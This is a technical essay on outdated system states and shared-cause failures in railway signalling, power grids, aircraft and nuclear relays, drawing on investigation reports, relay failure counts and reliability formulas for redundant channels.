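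During a restart, the server should resend all the temporary restrictions to the radio block centre. This time, it didn't send those between Dovey Junction and Pwllheli, but the terminal showed them as loaded. The signallers allowed trains to run again at about 11:19 p.m.

All seven speed restrictions were still needed, because they slowed trains near level crossings so that people crossing had time to see a train coming. The next morning, three trains ran over the line without any driver reporting a problem. At about 10:02 a.m., a fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. At that speed, anyone at the crossing would have had three-eighths of the intended warning time. There was no accident. The driver then reported a fault with his display, and a technician discovered that the data had been missing for almost eleven hours.

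Drivers were a weak check on the system. Railway rules required them to know about the restrictions from weekly notices, but the first three trains passed without a report.

European safety standards called for an independent check that the restrictions had loaded, and the supplier, Ansaldo STS, intended signallers to make it by looking at the terminal. RAIB found a single point of failure in the software that affected both the upload and the display. However carefully the signallers looked, they could see only what the faulty software displayed. The upload and the check on it were therefore subject to a common-cause failure.

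The reviewers missed the weakness partly because the safety case relied on documents from another project that was still in development. That project later changed its design in a way that happened to mitigate the weakness. Neither Network Rail, which owns the line, nor the independent safety assessor knew about the change.

If restarts had been equally frequent since the system entered full service in March 2011, there would have been roughly 65 to 80 before this one. Most presumably restored the restrictions correctly, but nobody can confirm this from the terminal's displays.

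RAIB made five recommendations, including a technical fix so that signallers would not have to check the upload. More than four years after the report, a letter from the rail regulator, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), listed two of the five as closed.

### An alarm system that went quiet

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, power failed across a large part of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The blackout began in Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's control room relied on software that compared incoming measurements with limits and raised an alarm when a line disconnected or a voltage fell too low.

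The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) places the last valid alarm at 2:14 p.m., after which the alarm program stalled. Engineers later traced the stall to a race condition, in which two processes write to the same data at once. The corrupted data sent the program into an endless loop, and events piled up unprocessed.

When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 2:41 p.m., all its programs moved to a backup server, including the alarm program in its stalled state. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m., but the alarms still didn't work. The technicians hadn't checked this with the operators and believed that they had solved the problem.

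FirstEnergy's redundancy failed because the handover copied the fault to the backup along with the rest of the memory. The backup protected against hardware failure, but the hardware had not failed. Starting a backup with empty memory avoids copying such faults but loses the record of recent events.

The operators had no warning that their alarm system had stalled. Measurements still reached their screens, although the screens updated slowly, and the operators could have checked the condition of a particular line by looking it up. But they relied on alarms to know where to look, and a stalled alarm list looks the same as one with no new alarms. At 2:27 p.m. a major line disconnected and reconnected. A neighbouring utility phoned about it a few minutes later, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and found nothing to confirm the report.

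Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three more major lines disconnected, weakening the supply to the Cleveland area. The operators did not realize that their alarm system had failed until about the end of that period, nearly an hour and a half after it stalled. The loss of another line at 4:06 p.m. started a cascade that nobody could stop by hand. According to The Register (2004), 50 million people lost power in eight states and Canada.

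MISO, the regional coordinator, also had an out-of-date view of the grid that afternoon. It used a program that estimated the condition of the whole network from scattered measurements, normally every few minutes. After the program produced a solution that matched the measurements poorly, an analyst turned off its automatic trigger to find the cause and forgot to turn it back on. This maintenance setting remained after the work was done, rather like the shutdown mode at Rancho Seco. Staff turned the trigger back on at about 2:40 p.m., but the program then failed to reach a solution because its model still showed the Stuart-Atlanta line in service after it had disconnected. With a working program, MISO might have noticed the trouble that FirstEnergy was missing.

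### A check for old data that could itself stop

The Boeing 787's common data network carries messages with the aircraft's speed, altitude, attitude and engine readings. A monitoring function uses timestamps to check the age of each message, which should prevent the pilots' displays from showing old readings as current.

In March 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that this monitor could be lost once an aircraft had been powered continuously for 51 days. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required airlines to switch the electrical power off and on repeatedly, at intervals set by a Boeing bulletin. The directive describes what the loss could lead to if a network switch also failed:

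- misleading attitude or altitude on both pilots' displays
- misleading airspeed on both displays, with no failure warning and no stall or overspeed warning
- misleading engine readings for both engines

The danger arises only if two faults occur. Losing the monitor does no immediate harm and may give no sign, so the aircraft keeps flying with normal readings but no protection against outdated ones. If a switch then fails, it could send outdated data to the displays, which would show it as valid. The two pilots normally compare their instruments to catch a bad reading, but this is of little use if both sets are misleading.

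The directive does not describe any flight on which this happened. It is based on a report that the monitor could be lost, and the FAA judged the possible consequences serious enough to skip the usual public comment period. The rule covered 196 US-registered aircraft, at an estimated labour cost of $85 per aircraft for each power cycle.

FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) equates the 51-day limit with 1,000 hours, but 51 days is 1,224 hours, and 1,000 hours is just under 42 days. The directive itself gives the limit only in days and doesn't explain it. Such limits often come from a counter overflowing. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days, which is close to 51 but doesn't match it.

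An airline that regularly shut its aircraft down completely would never reach the limit. Power cycling also got the Vogtle sequencer working again, but on the Cambrian line a restart caused the problem. Whether a restart clears a bad state or introduces one depends on what the system has to reload and whether an independent check confirms that it has done so.

### A failed accelerometer that came back into use

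An aircraft's computers also store information about their own parts. The Boeing 777's air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) calculates motion from several accelerometers and gyroscopes. It has more of these sensors than it needs, so it can exclude one that fails and continue without maintenance.

In 2001, an accelerometer failed in the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777. The ADIRU correctly excluded it, and the aircraft flew on for about four years. On 1 August 2005, while the aircraft was climbing out of Perth on flight 124 to Kuala Lumpur, a second accelerometer failed. The software excluded that one and began using the first again, although its readings were still wrong.

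The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event* (2007) reports that as the aircraft passed about 38,000 feet, the crew saw a low-airspeed message appear, the sideslip indicator swing fully to the right, and the airspeed display show the aircraft close to its maximum and minimum speeds at once. The nose then pitched up. The Federal Aviation Administration's emergency directive, reproduced in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*, says that the aircraft climbed above 41,000 feet and slowed to 158 knots, which set off the stall warning. The crew disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth.

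The crew had no warning because the ADIRU was designed to tolerate one failed accelerometer without alerting anyone. This saved the airline a repair it didn't strictly need, but it meant that one more failure could send the software down a path nobody had tested. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper in NASA's technical reports collection, notes that the error had been in the ADIRU software since the original version and had escaped testing.

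The Flight 124 accident was the reverse of the Vogtle lock-up. The stored record that the accelerometer had failed was still correct in 2005, and the software should have kept acting on it. Clearing memory more readily would have made this accident more likely. The software was outdated in treating the accelerometer as fit for use, which had been correct until 2001.

### The 1.2-second memory on Qantas flight 72

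On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft sharply nose-down because a memory period designed to bridge short interruptions ended at the wrong moment.

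The harmful spikes were in the *angle of attack*, the angle at which air meets the wing. Too large an angle stalls the aircraft, so the flight control computers push the nose down if the angle becomes dangerous. The computers received three measurements of the angle, one through each ADIRU, and normally used the average of the first two, with the third as a comparison.

The computers had two defences against a bad value from the first or second unit:

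1. If a value differed too much from the others, the computers ignored the current average and used the last good one for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted for more than 1 second, they stopped using that unit for the rest of the flight.

Let *t* be the time since the computers detected the first spike, α₁ and α₂ the two measured angles, and α₀ the last good average. Unless the second rule has removed the unit, the value in use is:

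$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} \alpha_0 & 0 \le t < 1.2\ \text{s} \\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\alpha_1(t) + \alpha_2(t)\right) & t = 1.2\ \text{s} \end{cases}$$

A single 0.4-second spike does no harm, because both measurements are normal again when the memory period ends. A continuous fault is also harmless, because the computers reject the unit after 1 second, before they would use its value.

Suppose one spike lasts from 0 to 0.4 seconds and another from 1.1 to 1.5 seconds. The first is too short for the computers to reject the unit. When the memory period ends at 1.2 seconds, the second spike has lasted only 0.1 seconds, so the computers still haven't rejected the unit. They then return to using the current average, which includes the second spike.

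More generally, the second spike has to start between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds after the first is detected and still be present at the 1.2-second mark. Random isolated spikes would rarely meet these conditions, but the faulty ADIRU produced spikes in bursts, which gave this combination many chances to occur.

Some of the false angles were about 50.6°, while the true angle in cruise was around 2°. Their average, about 26°, would mean a deep stall. The computers commanded the nose down, and the captain's first pull on the control stick seemed to have no effect. A second, smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

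Nine of the twelve crew and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. According to the ATSB, at least 60 passengers were seated without seat belts fastened, and unbelted passengers were injured at a much higher rate.

The crew received many alarms, including contradictory stall and overspeed warnings, but none indicated that the flight control computers were about to accept a false angle. The ADIRU had labelled the spikes as valid data. Having three units didn't help, because the computers that compared them all used the same flawed method.

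The last good angle of attack is a reasonable substitute for a second or so of cruising flight, and it was far closer to the truth than the value that replaced it. The weakness was that the memory expired after 1.2 seconds whether or not the measurement had recovered. Airbus later changed the software.

### A turbine valve that closed every four seconds

Early on 11 January 2019, power swung back and forth across the Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid that serves most of eastern North America. The swings lasted 17 minutes and 42 seconds, from 08:44:41 to 09:02:23 UTC (Fritch, 2019, *EI Oscillation Event*). They were about 200 megawatts around Florida and 50 megawatts in New England.

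The source was a steam turbine at a power plant in Florida. If the generator suddenly can't deliver power to the grid but steam keeps driving the turbine, the machine can speed up until it breaks. To protect against this sudden loss of electrical load, such turbines have a system that compares the power going in with the power coming out and closes valves in the steam path when the difference is too large.

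The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2022) reports that a connection to an instrument measuring the generator's voltage had failed at this plant. The protection closed and reopened the valves about every four seconds. The false voltage probably made the electrical output look too low for the amount of steam entering, so the valves closed. Once less steam was entering, the apparent imbalance disappeared and the valves reopened, which brought it back. This cycle would have repeated about 265 times over the whole event.

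A single turbine wouldn't normally disturb half a continent, but this one did because it pushed the grid at one of the grid's natural frequencies, 0.25 cycles per second, or one cycle every four seconds. At such frequencies, distant groups of generators in a large grid swing against each other.

Regional coordinators noticed the swings on synchronised grid sensors and contacted each other by hotline. Operators at plants across the region noticed them too, but nobody could readily see the source. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, says the oscillation ended when the plant's operator removed the unit from service by hand. PJM (2021), a grid operator in the region, later listed shared tools for detecting oscillations and locating their source among the lessons.

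The protection did not latch. It reset after each closure, which a designer might want for a real but brief imbalance, and the false input then triggered it again. If the protection had tripped the turbine after several repeats, the grid would have lost one generating unit, which happens regularly on large grids, and the swings would probably have stopped much sooner. The nuclear designers' reason for making protective actions run to completion also applies here.

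### Persistent commands and outdated pictures

| Case | What the system acted on | Actual condition | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzhou, 2011 | Track section empty | Train stopped in it | Outdated picture |
| Cambrian line, 2017 | Display showed restrictions loaded | Control computer didn't have them | Outdated picture |
| Blackout, 2003 | No new alarms | Lines disconnecting | Outdated picture |
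| Boeing 787, 2020 | Old flight data could pass as current | No event described | Possible outdated picture |
| Malaysia 124, 2005 | Accelerometer fit for use | Failed since 2001 | Outdated picture of its own parts |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | False angle accepted after a 1.2-second memory | Normal cruise | Protective action on false data |
| Eastern Interconnection, 2019 | False imbalance | Turbine still connected to the grid | Protective action that kept repeating |

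None of the seven cases involves a latched protective signal that outlasted its purpose and blocked the next command, as happened at Vogtle. The 2019 turbine comes closest, but the persistent fault was the bad measurement behind the signal, so restarting the turbine's controller would presumably have changed nothing while the connection was still broken. Qantas 72 also involved a protective action, but it was brief. The evidence for lock-up therefore still comes almost entirely from nuclear plants. This may be due as much to how thoroughly their regulator publishes control logic as to any difference in the equipment.

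Outdated pictures of a system's state seem more widespread than blocked commands, at least in that they appear in all three industries here, and they are harder to notice. An operator whose pump doesn't start may see that it is idle, but the Machynlleth signallers' screen showed exactly what they expected.

### What an investigation can establish

Investigators are best at explaining how a failure happened. For the Cambrian incident, the supplier built a replica of the signalling system in a French laboratory and ran it through different scenarios to reproduce the failure. This was necessary partly because nobody had captured all the data needed to explain the original event, and RAIB recommended a process for capturing such data in future. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and this is one reason investigators know the timing of the Qantas events so precisely.

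Even a thorough investigation can fail to find the initial cause. The ATSB explained how the spikes led to the pitch-down, but it never established what made the ADIRU produce them. RAIB uses fixed wording to show how certain it is about a cause. It states a cause without qualification only if the evidence supports that the factor was present and that it contributed directly. It uses "probable" if a small doubt remains and "possible" if the doubt is larger.

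It is also difficult to decide where to stop tracing an accident's causes. The Register's account treats the silent alarm failure as one of the direct causes of the 2003 blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and says that "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor were not its causes. The two accounts agree on the facts, but an engineer who wants to prevent stalled alarms needs the first, while a regulator deciding whom to hold responsible for untrimmed trees and untrained staff needs the second.

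The purpose of an inquiry also affects its findings. RAIB's reports don't assign blame, whereas the Chinese inquiry into the Wenzhou collision blamed 54 people, Railway Gazette reports. The published Chinese report lacked some technical details. According to Han, it listed design flaws, poor management and a poor emergency response as causes. These are plausible, but the list doesn't show how much each contributed.

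Investigations are much less useful for estimating how often these faults occur, because the outcome largely decides which events investigators examine. International rules require countries to investigate aircraft accidents, and a serious injury on board can be enough to make an event an accident. In the Qantas case, the same ADIRU had produced similar spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006. The aircraft didn't pitch down, and the event attracted little attention until investigators went back through the records after the 2008 accident. A similar failure on another Qantas A330 in December 2008 also injured nobody, but by then investigators were already looking for such failures.

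A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let *p* be the share of failures that end badly and *q* the chance that anybody investigates a harmless one, and suppose that investigators examine every bad outcome. The share of severe cases among all those investigated is then:

$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}$$

If one failure in a hundred ends badly and investigators examine all of those but only 2% of the rest (*q* = 0.02), about a third of the investigated cases will be severe. These numbers are invented, but any small *q* makes severe outcomes look much more common than they are. For stale states, *q* is probably very small, because a harmless one often clears without leaving a trace.

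Severity also depends on circumstances unrelated to the fault. If every passenger on Qantas flight 72 had been wearing a seat belt, the flight control computers would have made the same error, but far fewer people would have been hurt. On the Cambrian line, the train met nobody at the crossing. RAIB investigated anyway, as the ATSB did with flight 124. Those two reports are valuable because they describe failures with mechanisms as serious as those at Wenzhou and on Qantas 72, caught before anybody was killed or badly hurt.

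## Counts of failures that share one cause

To learn how often several parts fail from the same cause, engineers need records of minor failures found in routine tests as well as failures serious enough to investigate. One of the most detailed collections of these records covers a single type of relay used in many American nuclear plants.

### One relay type in 35 reactors

The MDR relay, made by the American company Potter & Brumfield, has a rotor that turns 30 degrees when current flows through the relay's coils. This moves the contacts, and two springs turn the rotor back when the current stops. Plants used these relays to trip reactors, start safety equipment and control diesel generators.

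*Potter & Brumfield Model MDR Rotary Relay Failures* (Spence, 1993) reports 124 failures from 1984 to 1992 among roughly 3,000 MDR relays at 35 reactors. Spence, who worked for the NRC, began the study after two MDR relays at the River Bend plant in Louisiana wrongly triggered safety equipment within four days. He took 92 of the failures from the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System, a voluntary industry database, and the other 32 from event reports, inspection reports and site visits.

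Heat caused many of the failures. Many of the relays carry current day and night, and their hot coils gave off vapour from a varnish coating. The vapour condensed on the shaft and bearings, and chlorine from rubber and PVC parts corroded the metal there, until the shaft turned slowly or stuck. Sulphur from the varnish attacked the silver contacts, so some relays turned correctly but passed no current. In alternating-current versions, a copper ring could come unglued and get wedged beside the rotor.

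The contacts of an ordinary MDR relay should follow the current in its coil, without retaining an earlier state. If varnish makes the shaft stick while the coil is energised, the contacts stay in that position after the current stops. Everything connected to them then responds to this stale state as if the current were still flowing.

Plants with Combustion Engineering reactors had 82 such failures among 1,097 relays, while plants with Westinghouse reactors had 8 among 802. Voltage partly explains the difference. Combustion Engineering had fitted stronger power supplies because relays at some plants weren't switching on reliably. At Palo Verde, coils rated for 28 volts then ran at an average of 31, so they got hotter and released more vapour. All of Palo Verde's failures occurred in cabinets without forced ventilation, but the plant's owner blamed the voltage and didn't consider airflow a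 significant factor. Spence found no explanation for the low number at Westinghouse plants.

### How many failed together

All 124 failures were common-cause failures in a broad sense. Spence followed an NRC method that requires parts to fail by the same mechanism, but not at the same time. He included a failure if an analysis had established such a mechanism or if the symptoms matched one. He left out seven database entries because the cause was outside the relay, such as a blown fuse, or because it was uncertain whether the relay had failed.

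Relays that fail together are the more direct threat to redundancy. According to the study's summary, about a third of the failures occurred in ten events of this kind, but its table lists eight events with 26 relays, or 21% of the total. Including two more events, in which plants replaced three and five relays at once, would raise the share to 27%, but the records don't show that more than one relay in either group was faulty. A quarter is probably a safer estimate than a third.

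In five of the events, the failed relays served redundant equipment, which defeated the assumption that only one part fails at a time:

| Date | Relays | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | 2 | Position lights for relief valves worked intermittently |
| June 1991 | 3 | Reactor trip breakers would not reset |
| October 1991 | 3 | Trip breakers in two channels would not reset |
| June 1992 | 2 | Reactor trip logic responded too slowly in two channels |
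| September 1992 | 2 | Motors driving two recirculation pumps would not trip |

These events differ greatly in seriousness. The first affected only an indication. In both 1991 events, the breakers stayed open, which is the safe position for a reactor. The September 1992 event, at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, was more worrying. Stopping the recirculation pumps in a boiling-water reactor lowers its power. Both relays had stuck in the energised position, so neither motor would have stopped on command.

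"Together" is also a loose term here. The two River Bend relays failed four days apart, and the table counts them as one event. Test intervals for MDR relays ranged from a week to 18 months, so a test could find two failures on the same day that had occurred many months apart. The timing matters to an engineer trying to decide whether one shock disabled both relays or they wore out separately, but not to an operator who needs both trains.

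### When the repair brings its own shared fault

Replacing a whole population of faulty relays removes one common cause and can introduce another. Potter & Brumfield replaced the varnish with epoxy, which gives off far less vapour, and Palo Verde installed modified relays. In April 1989, 10 of the 44 modified relays the plant tested had problems within a week of continuous use, and five didn't turn back at all when the current stopped. During manufacture, epoxy had splashed onto surfaces where the rotor and the fixed part of the relay meet. The epoxy hardened while the relays were in use and glued those surfaces together.

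A similar mistake affected a debate about how often to test relays. In 1991, owners of Combustion Engineering reactors asked that most plants test these and similar relays every 18 months instead of every six. In September 1993 they argued that the newer MDR relays had failed only five times in 17 years of operating experience. The NRC's *Request for Additional Information Concerning C-E Owners Group Request* (1994) reports that three months later, seven of eight relays at the Waterford plant in Louisiana were found to have shafts with the wrong amount of free movement because their coils were too large. The manufacturer had already reworked the relays to correct oversized coils, but had measured the coils against the wrong specification. The NRC asked the owners to show that the relays were reliable enough or to keep the existing interval for at least two more years.

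At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the fault was in latching relays made by Struthers-Dunn, which are designed to hold their last position mechanically even if the power fails. *Root Cause Analysis of Struthers-Dunn Operate-Reset Relay Latch Failures* (Bersak, 1996) identified 15 occasions in 1996 when such relays at Salem's second unit had failed to latch or had released by themselves. The plant had bought many of these relays to replace older ones with corroded contacts.

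In about 1993, the manufacturer had changed a bracket in a way that stretched the latch spring less and so weakened its pull. The latch could then bounce out of place when the relay's moving arm struck it. About 10% of the new relays failed to latch in tests before installation. In one case, a valve opened fully and then closed again without a command. In another, a valve that should have opened automatically to protect a pump switched to manual just as the flow fell to the level at which the valve was needed. A third relay let a boric acid pump stop without an alarm when the operator released the start button.

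Bersak called the weak latch a means of common-mode failure across the systems that used these relays. The Salem relays lost a state that was still valid, as also happened on Malaysia Airlines flight 124. But this is the reverse of a stale signal, which persists after it is no longer valid.

The NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 12, 2026* (2026) describes the newest case, which again involves MDR relays. The South Texas Project reported that eleven MDR-style relays made by TE Connectivity had failed early across its two reactors since 2023, and that chillers needed for safety had become inoperable. A subcontractor had ground the rotors too small. The looser fit made the coils draw more current and overheat until their windings shorted.

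The report is good evidence of a shared manufacturing defect. Two units had the same fault because their relays came from the same production, all made after mid-2020. The report isn't evidence of a stale signal, since the relays burned out and it doesn't describe any contact or command that stayed on too long. It also doesn't give the number of relays installed or the dates of the individual failures, so readers can't use it to calculate a failure rate or tell whether redundant chillers were ever out of service at once.

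### How analysts weight a partial failure

Larger databases cover pumps, valves, diesel generators and other components, so they need rules that work for all of them. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, maintain one such database for American plants. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, runs an international one, ICDE, through which member countries exchange reports of common-cause events.

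In the American database, an analyst codes an event as common-cause if two or more similar components failed or deteriorated from a shared cause, close enough in time to threaten the function they serve. Because many events fall short of a complete failure, the analyst gives each component an impairment score from 0 to 1, and uses further factors for how close together the failures were and how likely they were to share a cause. ICDE grades each component as failed, degraded, showing early signs of a fault, or working.

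The relays at San Onofre show why partial failures matter. In the summer of 1991, one of the four relays that operated a reactor's trip breakers failed to reset after a test because a copper ring had fallen beside its rotor. According to Spence, engineers inspected the other three and found a ring completely detached in one and a loose ring in another. A count of failed relays would give one. Suppose instead that an analyst scores the four relays 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and treats the scores as independent chances of failure. With *w* for the weight given to exactly one, two or three failures:

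$$\begin{aligned}
w_1 &= 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45\\
w_2 &= 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.50\\
w_3 &= 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05
\end{aligned}$$

The same inspection now adds 0.5 to the count of events in which two relays fail and 0.05 to the count of events in which three fail. These scores are invented, but they illustrate how strongly the result depends on the analyst's judgement. Raising the score for the loose ring from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the weight for three failures fivefold, to 0.25.

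The weight given to a few events can have a large effect on a safety estimate. River Bend's owner had four MDR relay failures in about 6,000 demands, two of them close together. The owner used the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that also affect its redundant partners, and estimated that the reactor protection system was 25 times as likely to fail as generic data implied.

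### Does any count record a signal that stayed on?

Spence lists each failure with its date, relay model, voltage, plant system, effect and mechanism, but has no code for a signal that outlasted its cause. Such signals can be identified only from the short descriptions, about a dozen of which mention equipment that would not shut off, trip or reset. Heaters stayed on, a cooling fan kept running, an alarm would not clear, and a safety signal remained after a reactor trip.

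These entries allow a rough estimate. Spence calculated an average of 0.0068 failures per relay per year. If a tenth of the failures left something on that should have gone off, the rate would be:

$$0.0068 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0007 \text{ per relay per year}$$

That is about one in every 1,500 years of relay operation, or two a year among 3,000 relays. The estimate is uncertain. One of the dozen relays had burned out and another had contacts that closed slowly, so not every case involved a held signal. The estimate also leaves out some entries that describe equipment failing to start but mention a relay stuck in its energised position.

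EPRI's *Plant Engineering* (2017), a later and much larger collection, is less helpful on this point. It examined 1,355 reports of relay failures from 1985 to 2017 and sorted common failures by the part that failed and the mechanism. Several of its categories could include signals that stayed on. Contacts can weld shut, and thin whiskers of tin can grow between open contacts and connect them. The "sticking" category doesn't indicate whether the relay stuck on or off, and many of the original reports record only that a relay "failed to operate".

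Searching for the word "reset" wouldn't solve the problem, because it would find opposite faults. An MDR relay that "failed to reset" kept an old position, while a Salem relay that "spuriously reset" lost a valid one. At San Onofre, the relay that failed to reset left its breakers safely open. A useful code would have to record the equipment's actual state, the state it should have been in, and whether the difference blocked a later command.

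Databases of larger components usually describe what the component failed to do, such as start, run, open or close. Such a database would count the Vogtle diesel as a failure to start, just like a diesel with a flat battery. It would record the pump that Turkey Point's sequencer failed to start in much the same way. An analyst could tell the causes apart by reading the original reports, but only if their writers had recognised the stored state.

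The rough rate for MDR relays can't be used as the rate of stale states in general, because it counts only broken relays of one type. It leaves out lock-ups like Vogtle's, in which no part of the start circuits had failed.

### Missing reports and changing equipment

Plants under-report failures, and they under-report the links between failures even more. They had recognised and reported only two of the ten events that Spence classed as multiple failures. One plant submitted a single report to the industry database for 16 failed relays, many of which had no safety role. Nine plants with 309 relays between them reported no failures in nine years. Some may have had none, but Spence doubted that the reporting was complete. Plants tended to treat a failed relay as disposable, replace it and call the failure random.

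Intermittent faults are easy to miss. In December 1987, a diesel generator's breaker at the LaSalle plant in Illinois failed to close because the contacts in an MDR relay hadn't closed. The same relay had probably caused a similar failure in September, but tests at the time couldn't reproduce it. Many other MDR relays worked properly on the test bench after failing in service.

Testing can also conceal a shared fault. Plants usually test their trains at different times, so a test of one train seldom reveals that the other has failed. Spence thought a real demand was more likely than a test to expose both failures, unless staff tested the second train immediately after finding a fault in the first. A test can also cause a fault, because a relay may respond correctly and then stick as it returns to its normal position. The NRC warned that staff would then believe an inoperable system was ready.

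Other reports can make the count too high. A plant can retract an event notification after deciding that the event didn't meet the reporting rules, but a count based on the original notification would still include it. Salem's owner notified the NRC after a latching relay released during an earthquake test at a supplier. The owner then found that shaking would not be that strong at any of the relay's locations in the plant. The relay did fail the test, but it would have been wrong to count that failure as a loss of safety equipment at Salem.

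The number of relays in service was uncertain too. For 1984, the industry database listed 319 MDR relays, but Spence found 767. Using the smaller number would make the failure rate 2.4 times as high. Failures missing from the count would make the rate too low, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

Even when failures are counted correctly, the relays themselves may differ from year to year. Potter & Brumfield made 14 changes to the MDR design between 1985 and 1992, including new coil coatings, insulation and metals. Annual failures rose to 25 in 1988, fell to 6 in 1990 as plants replaced the overheated relays, and rose again to 18 in 1992 as other relays aged. An average over the whole period does not describe any of these groups of relays well.

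The same problem limits what later trends can show. EPRI found a marked fall in reported relay failures after 2010, but the industry records it searched don't include the number of relays in service. The fall could be due to better maintenance or to the replacement of relays with equipment whose failures are recorded under another heading. EPRI's study also left out relays mounted on circuit boards. For digital relays, its table of common failures lists electrical interference, drifting settings and failed components but no software errors. That is weak evidence that software rarely causes shared failures, because a search for "relay failure" would easily miss a program that did the wrong thing on working hardware.

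## What probability models say about redundancy and hidden faults

Two redundant trains seldom fail together, so a plant can't measure how reliable the pair is by waiting for double failures. Engineers instead calculate it from how often one train fails, how often staff test it and how much the trains have in common. These calculations work fairly well for parts that break, but much less well for stale states, which may not appear in test records or occur at a steady rate.

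### How long a hidden fault lasts

A protection channel consists of a sensor, its logic and the breaker or valve that it operates. In a simple model of one channel, silent failures that would stop it from acting occur at a constant rate λ, which reliability engineers call the dangerous undetected failure rate. Staff can find these failures only by testing the channel every *T* hours. Because a failure is equally likely to begin at any time between tests, it lasts half the interval on average.

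The *unavailability* of the channel is the chance that it wouldn't work if a demand arrived at a random moment. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is about λ*t*, so the average over the interval is:

$$U_1 = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If the failure rate λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 114 years, and staff test the channel once a year (every 8,760 hours), the unavailability is 4.4 × 10⁻³, so the channel would fail on about one demand in 230. Monthly tests would reduce the unavailability to a twelfth of that value.

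### What a second channel adds

Now add an identical channel, so that either one is enough. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time *t* is (λ*t*)², and the average is:

$$U_2 = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} = 2.6\times10^{-5}$$

The pair appears to be about 170 times as reliable as one channel. Squaring the single-channel figure would give 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because channels tested on the same day are both most likely to have failed towards the end of the same year. Testing them six months apart would lower the result to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

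Independence is the weak point. Let β, the beta factor, be the share of failures that disable both channels at once. Those failures act on the pair as if it were a single channel with rate βλ:

$$U_2 = \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

With β at 5%, independent failures contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and shared causes 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 90% of it from shared causes. The second channel now cuts the probability of failure by a factor of 18 instead of 170. A third channel would lower the total only to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, because this simple model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. Testing the original pair monthly would lower it to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

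The 5% is only an illustration. In the study of MDR relays, roughly a quarter of the failures happened in groups, although some of those groups didn't affect redundant equipment. The result also depends on these assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant, and λ*T* is small.
- Every test finds every fault, and repairs take no time.
- Staff test both channels at the same time.
- A shared cause disables both channels at the same moment.
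- Demands arrive independently of the faults.

Real equipment violates most of these assumptions to some degree. The MDR relays' failure rate rose and fell as the design changed and the relays aged. At Vogtle, the trip that cut power to the bus also set up the lock-up, so the fault and the demand occurred together.

### When the test clears the fault

Suppose that a stale latch appears at rate λₛ and blocks the next start, and that the test procedure begins with a reset or a power cycle. The reset clears the latch, the equipment starts and staff record a pass. Engineers usually estimate a failure rate by dividing the failures found by the hours in service, which here gives:

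$$\hat\lambda_s = \frac{0}{\text{hours in service}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat U = 0, \qquad \text{but}\quad U = \frac{\lambda_s T}{2}$$

If the true rate is again 10⁻⁶ per hour, the unavailability is 4.4 × 10⁻³, but the estimate from the plant's own data is zero. The formula is still correct for the true rate, because the test does end the fault. But engineers normally estimate the rate from test records, and here they can't. A longer run of passes would make them more confident in the false estimate of zero.

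A test may also miss a fault and leave it in place. Let *c* be the share of faults that the routine test can reveal, and *T*ₒ the interval between overhauls that reveal everything:

$$U = \frac{c\lambda T}{2} + \frac{(1-c)\lambda T_o}{2}$$

If yearly tests detect 90% of faults (*c* = 90%) and there is an overhaul every ten years, the unavailability is 8.3 × 10⁻³. The 10% of faults that the tests miss contribute slightly more to this figure than the 90% they detect.

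Some stale states have no failure rate. While grid power was available, each Turkey Point sequencer couldn't respond properly to signals from its own train for about four hours in every sixteen. Its unavailability for those signals was about 0.25, more than fifty times that of the channel above, and testing more often wouldn't have lowered it. Two sequencers with unrelated cycles would both be in this state about one-sixteenth of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if their cycles started together.

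### Why separate programs can fail together

*N-version programming* is meant to keep one programming error from disabling every redundant channel, as it could have at Turkey Point. Several teams separately write programs from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs, for instance by taking the majority of three. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that hardware redundancy inspired the idea. Engineers generally accept that hardware parts wear out independently, but that doesn't mean design mistakes are independent too.

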